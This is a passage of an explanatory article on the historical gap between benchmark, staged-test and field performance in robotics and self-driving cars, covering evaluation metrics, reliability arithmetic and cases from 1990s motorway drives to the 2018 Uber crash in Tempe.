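# Benchmark and Real-World Performance in Robotics and Self-Driving Cars: The Historical Gap and Its Use in Forecasting

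## What is compared, and how the gap is measured

In robotics and automated driving, the gap between benchmark and real-world performance is the difference between how well a machine does in a test set up for it and how well it does in ordinary use. The gap has often been wide. Cars steered themselves along motorways in the 1990s, decades before anyone could hail a driverless taxi, and robots folded towels in laboratories long before any company offered a robot for sale as household help.

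Engineers want to know how far they can trust cheap tests, because field trials are slow. Forecasters could also use the gap if the delay between a good test result and a working product were regular, since this year's test results would then give a rough date for future products. Whether the delay is regular depends partly on what one measures, because "gap" covers several quantities that do not change together.

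### Benchmarks, staged tests and field performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or recorded data with a scoring rule, and it usually runs on a computer. The benchmarks described here test a policy, the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. A driving benchmark may consist of thousands of recorded human drives. The policy receives the car's camera recordings and proposes a path, and the score depends on how close that path comes to the one the human took. This is an open-loop test because the policy never controls the car. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its braking and turning change the situations it faces next. BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulator benchmark of 1,000 everyday household activities with solid objects, soft materials and liquids. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, it gives partial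 credit for the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot has met.

Open-loop tests work well for labelling pictures but rather badly for machines that move. The essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that small errors in each action add up, and that a good policy compensates for them and recovers. A policy tested on a recording can do neither. Simulators restore the feedback but replace the world with a model. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list what such models leave out or get wrong, including how materials slip and deform on contact, how people behave, and how a battery's falling voltage weakens the motors. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, notes that faults appear in the field even after extensive simulation, and that faults found in simulation are often unlikely to occur in the field.

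A staged test is a physical trial whose place, objects or route the organisers chose or prepared. For example, a company drives reporters along a route it knows well, or a robot folds a pile of laundry in front of a camera. The physics is real, and some of these trials are long. The survey *Physical AI* cites one developer's report of 13 hours of continuous espresso making and more than two hours of laundry folding in a home that someone had chosen but that was new to the robot. The survey cautions that duration and outcomes alone do not show how often the machine was out of action or how much help it needed.

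Field performance is how well a system works in ordinary use, in conditions its makers did not arrange. A robotaxi picks up whoever calls it, in whatever weather, and a household robot handles whatever the family leaves in the laundry basket, every day for a year. This is the evidence that buyers and forecasters want, but it has limitations. The operator chooses the operating domain (the places, roads, weather and hours in which the system is meant to work) and can exclude the hardest junctions. Nobody can rerun a field event with a different program, and companies have discretion over much of what they publish.

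Rare events are the hardest to include in any test. A benchmark contains only those that its designers imagined or happened to record, and a staged drive of a few hundred miles will probably include none. Tests also leave out unprepared places, almost by definition. Long running times are a less obvious omission. *Physical AI* points out that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes. A working robot has to keep going for days, through flat batteries, dropped networks and rearranged furniture. Staged tests and field operations often involve a lot of human help, but the published score does not reflect it.

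### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure is the difference in success rate. A policy that completes 80% of tasks in a simulator and 55% of the matching physical tasks has a simulation-to-reality gap of 25 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated world and the real one. The distinction is useful because a robust policy can do equally well in both worlds even when the simulator is crude. The performance gap can also be negative, meaning that the policy does better in the real world. *AutoEval* (2025), a study of automated physical testing, found a policy that did very poorly at putting an aubergine in a sink in simulation but often succeeded at the physical version of the task.

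A difference in success rates is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) separates the share of whole tasks completed from the share of sub-tasks completed. A robot that completes the first nineteen of a task's twenty steps but always drops the cup on the last one scores 0% on whole tasks and 95% on sub-tasks.

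Rank agreement is how far a simulator puts competing policies in the same order as physical trials do. A developer choosing between two policies needs the order and can live with scores that are wrong. The usual statistic is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how nearly the simulated scores (x) and the physical scores (y) fall on a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

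Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found two weaknesses in r. It is lower when a simulator ranks the policies correctly but its scores follow a curve rather than a line when plotted against the real ones. And when the policies are all about equally good, r can vary widely because of differences that are mostly noise. Ordinary rank correlation, such as Spearman's, fixes only the first problem, because it counts errors in rank without considering how much the misranked policies differ in performance.

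Their remedy is mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each pair of policies, the violation is zero if the simulator ranks them in the right order; otherwise, it is the difference between their physical success rates. MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation. It ranges from 0, when the simulator ranks every pair correctly, to 1. Robotics papers now often report several of these statistics together. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, reports Pearson's and Spearman's correlations and MMRV.

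In a hypothetical example, three simulators score three policies, A, B and C, which succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of physical trials.

| Simulator | Simulated success of A, B, C | Average difference from physical | Pearson's r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40%, 50%, 60% | 13 points | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swapped | 40%, 60%, 50% | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Curved | 10%, 12%, 90% | 19 points | 0.88 | 0 |

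The physical scores lie −30, 0 and +30 points from their average, and the swapped simulator's scores lie −10, +10 and 0 points from theirs. The products add up to 300 and the square root in the formula is 600, so r is 0.5. The simulator ranks only B and C in the wrong order. They are 30 points apart in the physical trials, so the worst violations for A, B and C are 0, 0.30 and 0.30, and the MMRV is their average, 0.20. If B had succeeded in 77% of the physical trials, the same swap would have given an MMRV of only 0.02.

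The third measure is the lag, the number of years between the first convincing demonstration of a task and its routine use in the field. Most people want a forecast to estimate the lag, but it is the most subjective of the three measures because both "convincing" and "routine" call for judgement. If a task has not yet reached routine use, we know only that its lag is longer than the time since the demonstration.

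Each of these can shrink while another stays the same or gets worse. For example, if three policies succeed in 48%, 50% and 52% of physical trials and a simulator gives them 52%, 50% and 48%, no score is off by more than four points, yet r is −1. MMRV is only 0.03, because the policies' physical success rates are so close. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which compares simulators with physical robots, includes a real case. In one simulator, the researchers replaced the banana in a pick-and-place task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. The policies' success rates changed, but they stayed in the same order. This was one task in one simulator, so it proves only that one measure can change without another.

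The lag can also diverge from the other two measures. A towel-folding robot might succeed 95% of the time in the laboratory and 35% in homes, then reach 98% and 88% five years later. The difference would have fallen from 60 percentage points to 10. But if no household will keep a robot that fails on one towel in eight, the task is still not in routine use, and the lag has grown by five years.

### The arithmetic of reliability

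Much of the gap between a good demonstration and a useful product arises because tasks such as clearing a table or driving across a town take many steps, and the whole task fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) if each step succeeds 95% of the time, 82% if each succeeds 99% of the time, and 98% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. For the 20-step task to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.7% of the time.

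The independence assumption may not hold. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), which does the same calculation for software agents, calls the product an upper bound because errors cascade. That is right if engineers measured each step from a clean start, since a plate set down crooked makes the next grasp harder. But when failures cluster, the task's success rate can exceed the product. If a robot fails at every step in the 5% of kitchens that are too dark for its cameras, and at nothing elsewhere, each step succeeds 95% of the time and so does the whole task.

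Recovery changes the result even more. A robot that notices a failed step and retries it once, with the same odds of success, fails only 0.25% of its steps, so it finishes 95% of twenty-step tasks instead of 36%. This is one reason *Physical AI* distinguishes a 90% success rate with retries from 90% at the first attempt. It is also a reason to prefer whole-task success rates, where they exist, to rates calculated from individual steps.

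For machines that run continuously, a more natural measure is the mean distance between failures, which is the distance driven divided by the number of failures. For a household robot, hours or tasks can replace distance. A car that fails with probability 0.001 in any given mile has a mean distance of 1,000 miles between failures, but its chance of driving 1,000 miles without a failure is only about 37%.

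Engineers often count reliability in "nines". A 99% success rate is two nines, or one failure in 100 attempts, and 99.9% is three nines, or one in 1,000. Each added nine cuts failures by a factor of ten but raises the success rate by less than the one before. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a point. A household robot that does one chore a day would fail about every three months at 99% and about every three years at 99.9%.

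A difference in success rates can look negligible even when the failure rates differ greatly. A driving program that completes 99.99% of trips in a simulator and 99.9% on the road has a gap of 0.09 percentage points, but it fails ten times as often on the road as in the simulator. At high reliability, the ratio of failure rates is the better comparison. It is also the natural scale for a trend, though this doesn't show whether fitted reliability trends hold up.

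### How much testing a claim needs

A clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a robot has a true failure rate f and makes n independent attempts. The probability that all of them succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for f:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 50 successes in 50 trials, the formula gives 5.8%. A robot that fails about one time in seventeen would still complete 50 trials without a failure in one series out of twenty. Twenty successes in 20 trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, so each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes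 ten times as much testing to demonstrate.

Most robot experiments fall far short of this. *RoboLab* (2026) notes that when the success rate is near 50%, ten trials per task leave a margin of about 30 points either way, and reducing the margin to about ten points takes 100 trials. Small samples also make comparisons between policies less reliable. In a pancake task described in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that, despite this gap of more than 18 points, there is still a more than 10% chance that the policy with the lower score is the better one. The same review cites a team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs 50 physical trials per task and policy, without telling evaluators which policy they are watching. The team suspects that many robotics papers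 are measuring noise. A measured gap between simulated and physical performance includes noise from both tests, and the physical test usually has fewer trials.

For cars, the most serious failures are so rare that the formula requires a very large number of test miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) wrote the formula as C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the confidence level, R is the chance of driving a mile without a failure, and n is the number of miles. They used the American death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 99.9999989%. With C at 95%, n is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

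That is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes a perfect record. They also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to have an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% better than human drivers, if it really is.

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
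|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Establishing a 5% improvement over human drivers would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before putting them on sale. The table supports that conclusion for deaths. For crashes and injuries, a fleet needs far fewer miles: a few million without such an event would show that it matches the human rate. The total driverless mileage of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed that figure long ago.

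Several of the assumptions favour the self-driving cars. The report treats the human rate as known and fixed, although many crashes go unreported and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The calculation is also valid only if the system being tested stays the same. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, describes the argument as straightforward classical inference that assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Developers constantly change their software and move into new cities, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count. In practice, people pool the miles and accept that the total describes a family of similar systems.

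### Human help and the published rate

Everything so far depends on an observer being able to tell when the machine has failed, which is often unclear when a person is standing by.

A safety driver is a person in the vehicle who is there to take over. A disengagement occurs when a self-driving system hands control to a person or a person takes it. Remote assistance is help from a person elsewhere who advises or instructs a machine that otherwise acts by itself, for instance by confirming that a car may pass a parked lorry. In teleoperation, the distant person controls the robot's movements directly. If a teleoperated robot loads a dishwasher, the trial is evidence about the robot's arms and hands and the operator's skill, but not about the robot's policy.

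Human help can prevent a failure and so keep it out of the published rate. If a safety driver brakes in time to avoid a possible collision, the event is recorded as a disengagement instead of a crash. Developers can try to work out afterwards what the car would have done alone, as Kalra and Paddock describe, but the answer is a reconstruction. Disengagement counts are an awkward substitute for crash counts because a drop may reflect quieter streets instead of a better car. Nervous drivers also disengage more often than bold ones, and easy routes produce few disengagements. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that the records vary with reporting practice as well as operating conditions.

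Robot results are often hard to compare because human help can be counted in different ways. Suppose a robot attempts 100 chores and finishes 90, but in 15 of those a person had to free a stuck gripper or put an object back in reach. Its success rate is 90% with help and 75% without, and a company could truthfully put either figure in a press release. Intervention rates are also ambiguous. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the rate as the share of time during which an intervention is under way. *Habilis-β* (2026), a report on a robot policy, instead counts separate interventions over continuous runs of typically an hour, and includes every time the robot exceeds its time limit. Ten six-second rescues and a single one-minute rescue both take up 1.7% of an hour, but the ten short ones require someone to go to the robot ten times instead of once.

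When a run ends in a takeover, nobody knows how it would have finished, so *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* expresses the failure rate as a range. Suppose 500 runs include three plain failures and nine takeovers. The failure rate was 0.6% if every takeover was unnecessary, and 2.4% if every one averted a failure. Counting all twelve as failures and allowing for chance gives an upper limit of about 3.9% at 95% confidence, provided the runs are independent and alike. A developer who counted only the plain failures would report 0.6%, less than a sixth of that limit.

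## Self-driving from motorway demonstrations to public-road tests, 1987 to 2018

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, used cameras and computers to guide a van along an empty stretch of Autobahn. His group's website, Dyna-Vision, lists this as the first time vision guided a road vehicle at high speed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks heard a talk about the work that year. He thinks the idea that such cars might be practical only caught on with a contest in 2007 (*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*).

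On almost every drive in between, and for a decade afterwards, a person sat in the car or followed close behind, ready to intervene. The distances driven mean little unless we know what that person did.

### The motorway drives of the 1990s

Dickmanns developed his cars with Daimler-Benz in PROMETHEUS, a European research project. *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2021) reports that by 1991 a Daimler van was following another vehicle at up to 60 km/h on Fiat's test site near Turin. A year later his own van became the first vehicle in the world permitted to test such a system on any kind of public road in normal traffic, though nobody could run the tests alone. Because the van had a military number plate, he needed approval from only one army licensing officer, who had watched the work for six years.

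In the autumn of 1994, two Mercedes saloons carried guests along a busy three-lane motorway near Paris at up to 130 km/h. The computer proposed each lane change, the safety driver checked the traffic and switched on the indicator to approve it, and the computer then steered the car across. According to Dickmanns, this worked only in favourable light and surroundings.

In November 1995 one of those saloons, VaMP, made the best-known European drive, from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark. Computers controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes for more than 1,600 km, about 95% of the distance over which automatic driving was attempted. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* gives the longest uninterrupted stretch as about 160 km, and four others exceeded 100 km. The car usually travelled at 80 to 130 km/h, reached 180 km/h on a quiet section of road in the north, and rarely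 strayed more than 20 cm from the middle of its lane.

The safety driver still triggered all of the more than 400 lane changes, because the system had no rear view on this trip. At top speed he also had to look out for distant obstacles, because the cameras' range was too short. He drove through the roadworks himself. German roadworks use yellow lines that override the white ones, but the two look the same on black-and-white cameras. The program quit there, and if it restarted itself, it quit again. Roadworks were common and the system failed at nearly all of them, so its failures were not independent events that were equally likely at any kilometre.

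Todd Jochem and Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University had made a longer trip that July, under the name "No Hands Across America". They travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a converted Pontiac minivan. Automotive IQ's *Top Five* reports that the computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*. The steering program, RALPH, was only a few months old. According to Jalopnik, it had quickly matched its predecessor on local roads, and Pomerleau needed a greater variety of roads to test it properly.

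The American figure of 98% therefore describes an easier job than the German 95%. Neither tells us how often the system failed.

### How many failures fit into 2%

Suppose a computer drives a share s of a trip of D miles, and the average human takeover lasts ℓ miles. The number of takeovers is then

N = D(1 − s)/ℓ

Humans steered for 52 miles of the American trip. Summaries of the drive usually give this total without the number of takeovers or the longest unaided stretch. The same total could come from a system that often needed brief help or from one that needed help only a few times but for long stretches.

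| Average length of a takeover | Number of takeovers | Average distance steered between them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | about 5 | 540 miles |
| 1 mile | 52 | 54 miles |
| 0.1 mile | 520 | 5.4 miles |
| 88 feet (one second at 60 mph) | 3,120 | 0.9 miles |

In the last row, an extreme case, a driver who grabs the wheel for one second in every mile at 60 mph leaves the computer steering for more than 98% of the distance. But without that driver, the car might leave the road in the first few minutes. The percentage also rises if drivers hand control back to the computer sooner, even when the program is no better.

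On the German drive, the car covered 95% of the way by itself, once for 160 km at a stretch, but Dickmanns's group reported an average of only about 9 km between resets. That works out at roughly 180 interruptions in 1,600 km. The system recovered from more than half of them without help.

Human drivers on American roads have about one reported crash per 530,000 miles, based on the figures Kalra and Paddock used. A takeover isn't a crash, and many takeovers were probably unnecessary, but human drivers crashed far less often than people took over from the car. John Leonard, a roboticist quoted in Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training*, attributed the difficulty of the missing 1.8% to "unexpected moments", which he thought might require common-sense reasoning. Pomerleau's team was fairly cautious at the time and expected fully autonomous driving to take another 10 to 20 years, as he recalled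 twenty years later in an article republished by the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015).

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

On 13 March 2004, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the first of three contests for vehicles with nobody on board. It offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow in California to Primm in Nevada, in under ten hours. A control car followed each vehicle, and its crew could stop the vehicle by radio but could not steer it, so there was no doubt that the vehicles drove themselves.

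No vehicle got further than 7.4 miles. That surprised at least some of the organisers. *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (Popular Science, 2004) reports that the race manager had predicted for months that there would be a winner, although his deputy lowered expectations just before the start.

DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) gives a cause for every failure. Of 106 applicants, 15 qualified and two withdrew before the start. Four of the remaining 13 never left the starting area: one vehicle's brakes locked, one circled the wrong way and two hit walls. Another flipped over at its first right-angled turn. One ran into wire, one left the route and sat still for 90 minutes while its sensors searched for it, one went through a fence and could not get back, and one repeatedly reversed away from bushes. A rock the size of a football stopped a vehicle at mile 6. Another got stuck on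 a steep hill with its engine running because its program did not apply enough throttle. The last two got stuck on a mountain road. One of them was the leader, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, which veered off course on the switchbacks and got caught on a bank of earth.

Eight vehicles had completed the qualifying course that week, which was about 1.4 miles long and included obstacles like those DARPA expected on the real route. It was a reasonable staged test but much too short. The 13 starters covered about 29 miles in total and failed 13 times, or once every 2.2 miles. Vehicles failing at that rate would often complete a 1.4-mile course.

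DARPA repeated the race on 8 October 2005 over 132 miles, with a $2 million prize. Of the 195 teams that applied, 23 started and five finished, four of them in under ten hours. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph. The fifth finisher, a truck called TerraMax, spent the night in the desert and completed the course the next day. Of the 23 starters, 22 went farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

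### What changed in 19 months

In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) described the second contest as largely a software race, because all the vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing. The Stanford team had taken the same view and focused mainly on the driving software. Its car was a standard Volkswagen Touareg, which researchers from a Volkswagen laboratory helped adapt for computer control. Five laser range finders, a colour camera and radar scanned the ground ahead, while inertial sensors helped work out the car's position and tilt. The software combined these readings into a map of drivable ground, which it used to choose a direction and speed.

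Machine learning played an important part. Teams let their software learn from repeated runs which sensor readings meant passable ground, instead of relying only on prewritten rules for recognizing obstacles such as rocks and ditches. DARPA thought the success of this approach would matter well beyond driving.

Other teams improved their sensors. Carnegie Mellon's Red Team mounted its laser scanner on a stabilised platform to protect it from vibration. Team DAD, from California, built a rotating scanner with 64 sensors to scan in every direction. The team's vehicle drove only 26 miles, but Google's test cars later carried a spinning unit with 64 lasers.

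Stanford also tested earlier and for longer. It had a rough version of the whole system running in December 2004, ten months before the race, and then drove many hundreds of miles in real desert. A separate group that had not written the software did the testing. The long drives probably helped a good deal, since a 1.4-mile course will rarely reveal a fault that appears once in 50 miles. But the race was not a controlled experiment, so the results don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

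The 2005 starters covered about 1,110 miles in total, and 18 of them failed to finish. If each of those counts as one failure, the vehicles failed once every 62 miles, compared with once every 2.2 miles in 2004. That is a 27-fold improvement in 19 months, but part of it may be due to the course. In 2004 the vehicles reached mountain switchbacks within eight miles of the start. In 2005 DARPA arranged the difficulties in increasing order, from a dry lake bed at the start to a narrow mountain pass at the end, so a mediocre vehicle could travel further before it reached something it could not handle. The improvement was still real, since five vehicles got over the pass and finished, but 27-fold may overstate it.

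The 2005 qualifying rounds are an early example of short tests ranking teams in much the same order as a long one. DARPA staff scored videos from the teams, watched vehicles drive a 200-metre course, and then tested them on a 2.5-mile course at a California speedway. They found that each stage predicted the teams' order in the desert race well, though they reported no correlation coefficient. The speedway course was a poor guide to absolute performance, since 23 of the 43 teams completed at least one run there but only five vehicles finished the race.

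### What the contests left out

The desert races had no ordinary traffic. DARPA closed the area around the 2005 route more than two months in advance, sent the vehicles off five minutes apart and stopped them if it saw danger developing. It also supplied the route and the speed for each section, from 10 to 40 mph, so the software had to stay on the route and avoid obstacles but not choose where to go. DARPA concluded that working close to people in towns remained a challenge.

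DARPA's Urban Challenge took place on 3 November 2007 on the streets of a closed air base at Victorville, California, over about 60 miles. To create traffic, DARPA put 30 Ford saloons on the course, each with a safety cage and a professional driver. The robots had to merge, overtake, park, take turns at four-way stops and find another way round a blocked road. They received a map two days before the race and the list of places to visit five minutes before their start. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) describes how 150 officials judged the robots against the California Driver Handbook. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, ahead of Stanford's Junior.

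| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles on a closed air base |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 13 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Other traffic | None | None, apart from other entrants | Other entrants and 30 professional drivers |

Nearly half the field was out by mid-morning. TerraMax went off course in a car park, and officials stopped it just before it drove into a building. Another entry left the road and pulled into a carport. The cars from Cornell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collided at low speed, and officials separated them and let them continue.

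DARPA did not list pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights among the challenges in its account of the courses. The human drivers were experts who knew they were sharing the road with robots, and officials could halt every robot at once. The result shows that several teams' robots could follow the rules of the road among cooperative vehicles for a few hours, but it provides almost no evidence of how they would respond to a person stepping out between parked cars.

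### Google's ten routes

Google hired several contest veterans for the self-driving project it started in 2009, which later became Waymo. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave the engineers a list of ten difficult routes in California, each 100 miles long. The car had to complete each route without human intervention or disengagement. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), the team finished the first by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010.

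This staged test was harder than DARPA's in one respect, because the roads were public and full of ordinary drivers. But the team needed only one clean run on each route, and those runs were a tiny part of its driving. In October 2010 the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that Google's cars had covered more than 1,000 miles without intervention, about the combined length of the ten routes. The total at the time was 140,000 miles. Throughout those miles, a trained operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and an engineer in the passenger seat monitored the software, according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*.

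A car that needs help at random, once every 50 miles on average, has a chance of e⁻², or about 14%, of finishing 100 miles without help. If failed attempts don't count, the team would need about seven tries per route, or some 74 runs to complete all ten. Waymo gives no count of failed attempts. Even if there were none, by the formula for clean records, 1,000 miles without an intervention would be consistent with one every 334 miles. At that rate, a small taxi service that drove 50,000 miles a day would need 150 interventions a day.

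Passengers of a self-driving service also choose their own destinations and want to travel in the rain and at rush hour, whereas the engineers working through a list of routes knew where they were going and could study the road beforehand. Commenting on the old footage, Waymo says that demonstration videos are fun to make but that the real challenge is to scale up to millions of safe rides.

The project's next few years support this. The team worked on motorways first, because all the traffic there moves in one direction, and then on city streets. About five years into the project, a reporter from the news site The Atlantic Cities rode through Mountain View with a test driver at the wheel and Dmitri Dolgov, the software lead, beside him. The car drove smoothly until it met orange cones blocking its lane. It slowed and made a few false starts but did not merge into the next lane, which was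 clear, so the driver steered round the cones himself. Later he braked for a truck that had cut in, though he believed the car would have stopped anyway.

Between these two takeovers, the team staged a series of scenes. The car handled a cyclist who signalled and turned, people jaywalking, and a worker holding up a stop sign. It also merged smoothly out of a lane blocked by cones, though it had failed to handle cones on an ordinary street half an hour earlier. A reporter who saw only the staged scenes would have concluded that the car could handle cones.

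Eventually Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone from a park to a doctor's office in one of the project's small Firefly cars. X, Google's research laboratory, calls this the first fully self-driving trip on public roads. Because nobody sat ready to take over, the trip is much better evidence of the project's confidence in the car than a supervised run, but one successful trip is still very weak evidence of how often the car would fail.

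### Tesla's 2016 video

Unlike Google's reporter, people who watched the video Tesla released in October 2016 did not know which scenes the team had arranged. The nearly four-minute video showed a car driving through side streets, along a highway and into a car park while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands off the wheel. The opening text said that he was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video by writing that the car drove with "no human input at all" (Fortune, 2023).

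In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified under oath about how the company had made the video, as part of a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018. Reuters published his testimony the following January. The car had followed a predetermined route, and human drivers had intervened to take control, according to Boing Boing's *Tesla executive admits 2016 self driving demo video was staged* (2023). According to the Reuters report, carried in KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, Tesla's system could not then stop at a red light or set off again at a green one, although the video showed both. *Tesla promoting self-driving video was staged*, a discussion on a Tesla owners' forum, also mentions that a car hit a fence while parking itself. The forum is a second-hand source, but its account is consistent with Fortune's summary,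 in which Elluswamy acknowledged that the car had made mistakes.

Elluswamy defended the video by saying that the company had not meant to portray what customers could buy in 2016, according to Tech Newsday's *Tesla engineer says self-driving video was staged* (2023). Musk had reportedly told employees that the video would show what the car would be able to do in future. But The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* points out that the opening text was entirely in the present tense. Viewers could not tell whether they were watching a prototype on a prepared route or the product on sale.

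The final footage may contain a long stretch in which nobody touched the controls, but a forecaster could learn little from it. An edited video shows one success without the number of attempts, so it is compatible with nearly any failure rate below 100%. The DARPA races were more informative because every vehicle had one start, at a fixed time, and the organisers published what happened to all of them.

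### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds in detail. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber had mapped the loop's lanes, kerbs and signals in advance, but the map could not show who might cross the road.

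The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
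| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time and tracked her until the crash. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her an explicit goal, such as crossing the road, because she was away from a crosswalk.

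The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay its response by one second because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to act, but no alarm alerted her. By the end of the delay, a crash was unavoidable, and Uber's design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

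The Volvo had enough room to stop. It was still about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a car braking from 45 mph at the system's own limits (a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³) needs about 140 feet to stop.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as further factors.

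Several of Uber's decisions had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. The company switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019), while General Motors' subsidiary Cruise kept two. The German officer who licensed Dickmanns's van in 1992 had insisted on a crew.

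Supervised testing relies on a person to catch what the software misses. This works best when the software is bad enough that the driver has to intervene every few minutes. As failures become rarer, the driver has less to do and pays less attention, so supervision can get worse as the software improves. Uber's software design made this problem worse by leaving emergencies to a driver who was unlikely to be ready for them. A single crash can't establish how often Uber's cars failed, but it does show that a long record without crashes may depend on the alertness of the safety drivers, which Uber was hardly measuring.

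Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That may well be true, but it is the company's own result on one crash that its engineers had already studied closely. It shows that they fixed a fault they knew about, but doesn't show how the new software would handle one they had not yet encountered.

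## Robots in contests and laboratories, 2002 to 2019

The first robot to reach ordinary homes in large numbers was the Roomba, a crude vacuum cleaner. iRobot, a company Rodney Brooks had co-founded, launched it in 2002 for about $200 and sold more than a million in roughly two years. The mildness of its errors largely explains why such a crude robot came first. Unlike a car, which can kill someone by misjudging one pedestrian, a vacuum cleaner can miss a patch of carpet and clean it the next day.

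### The Roomba's forgiving task

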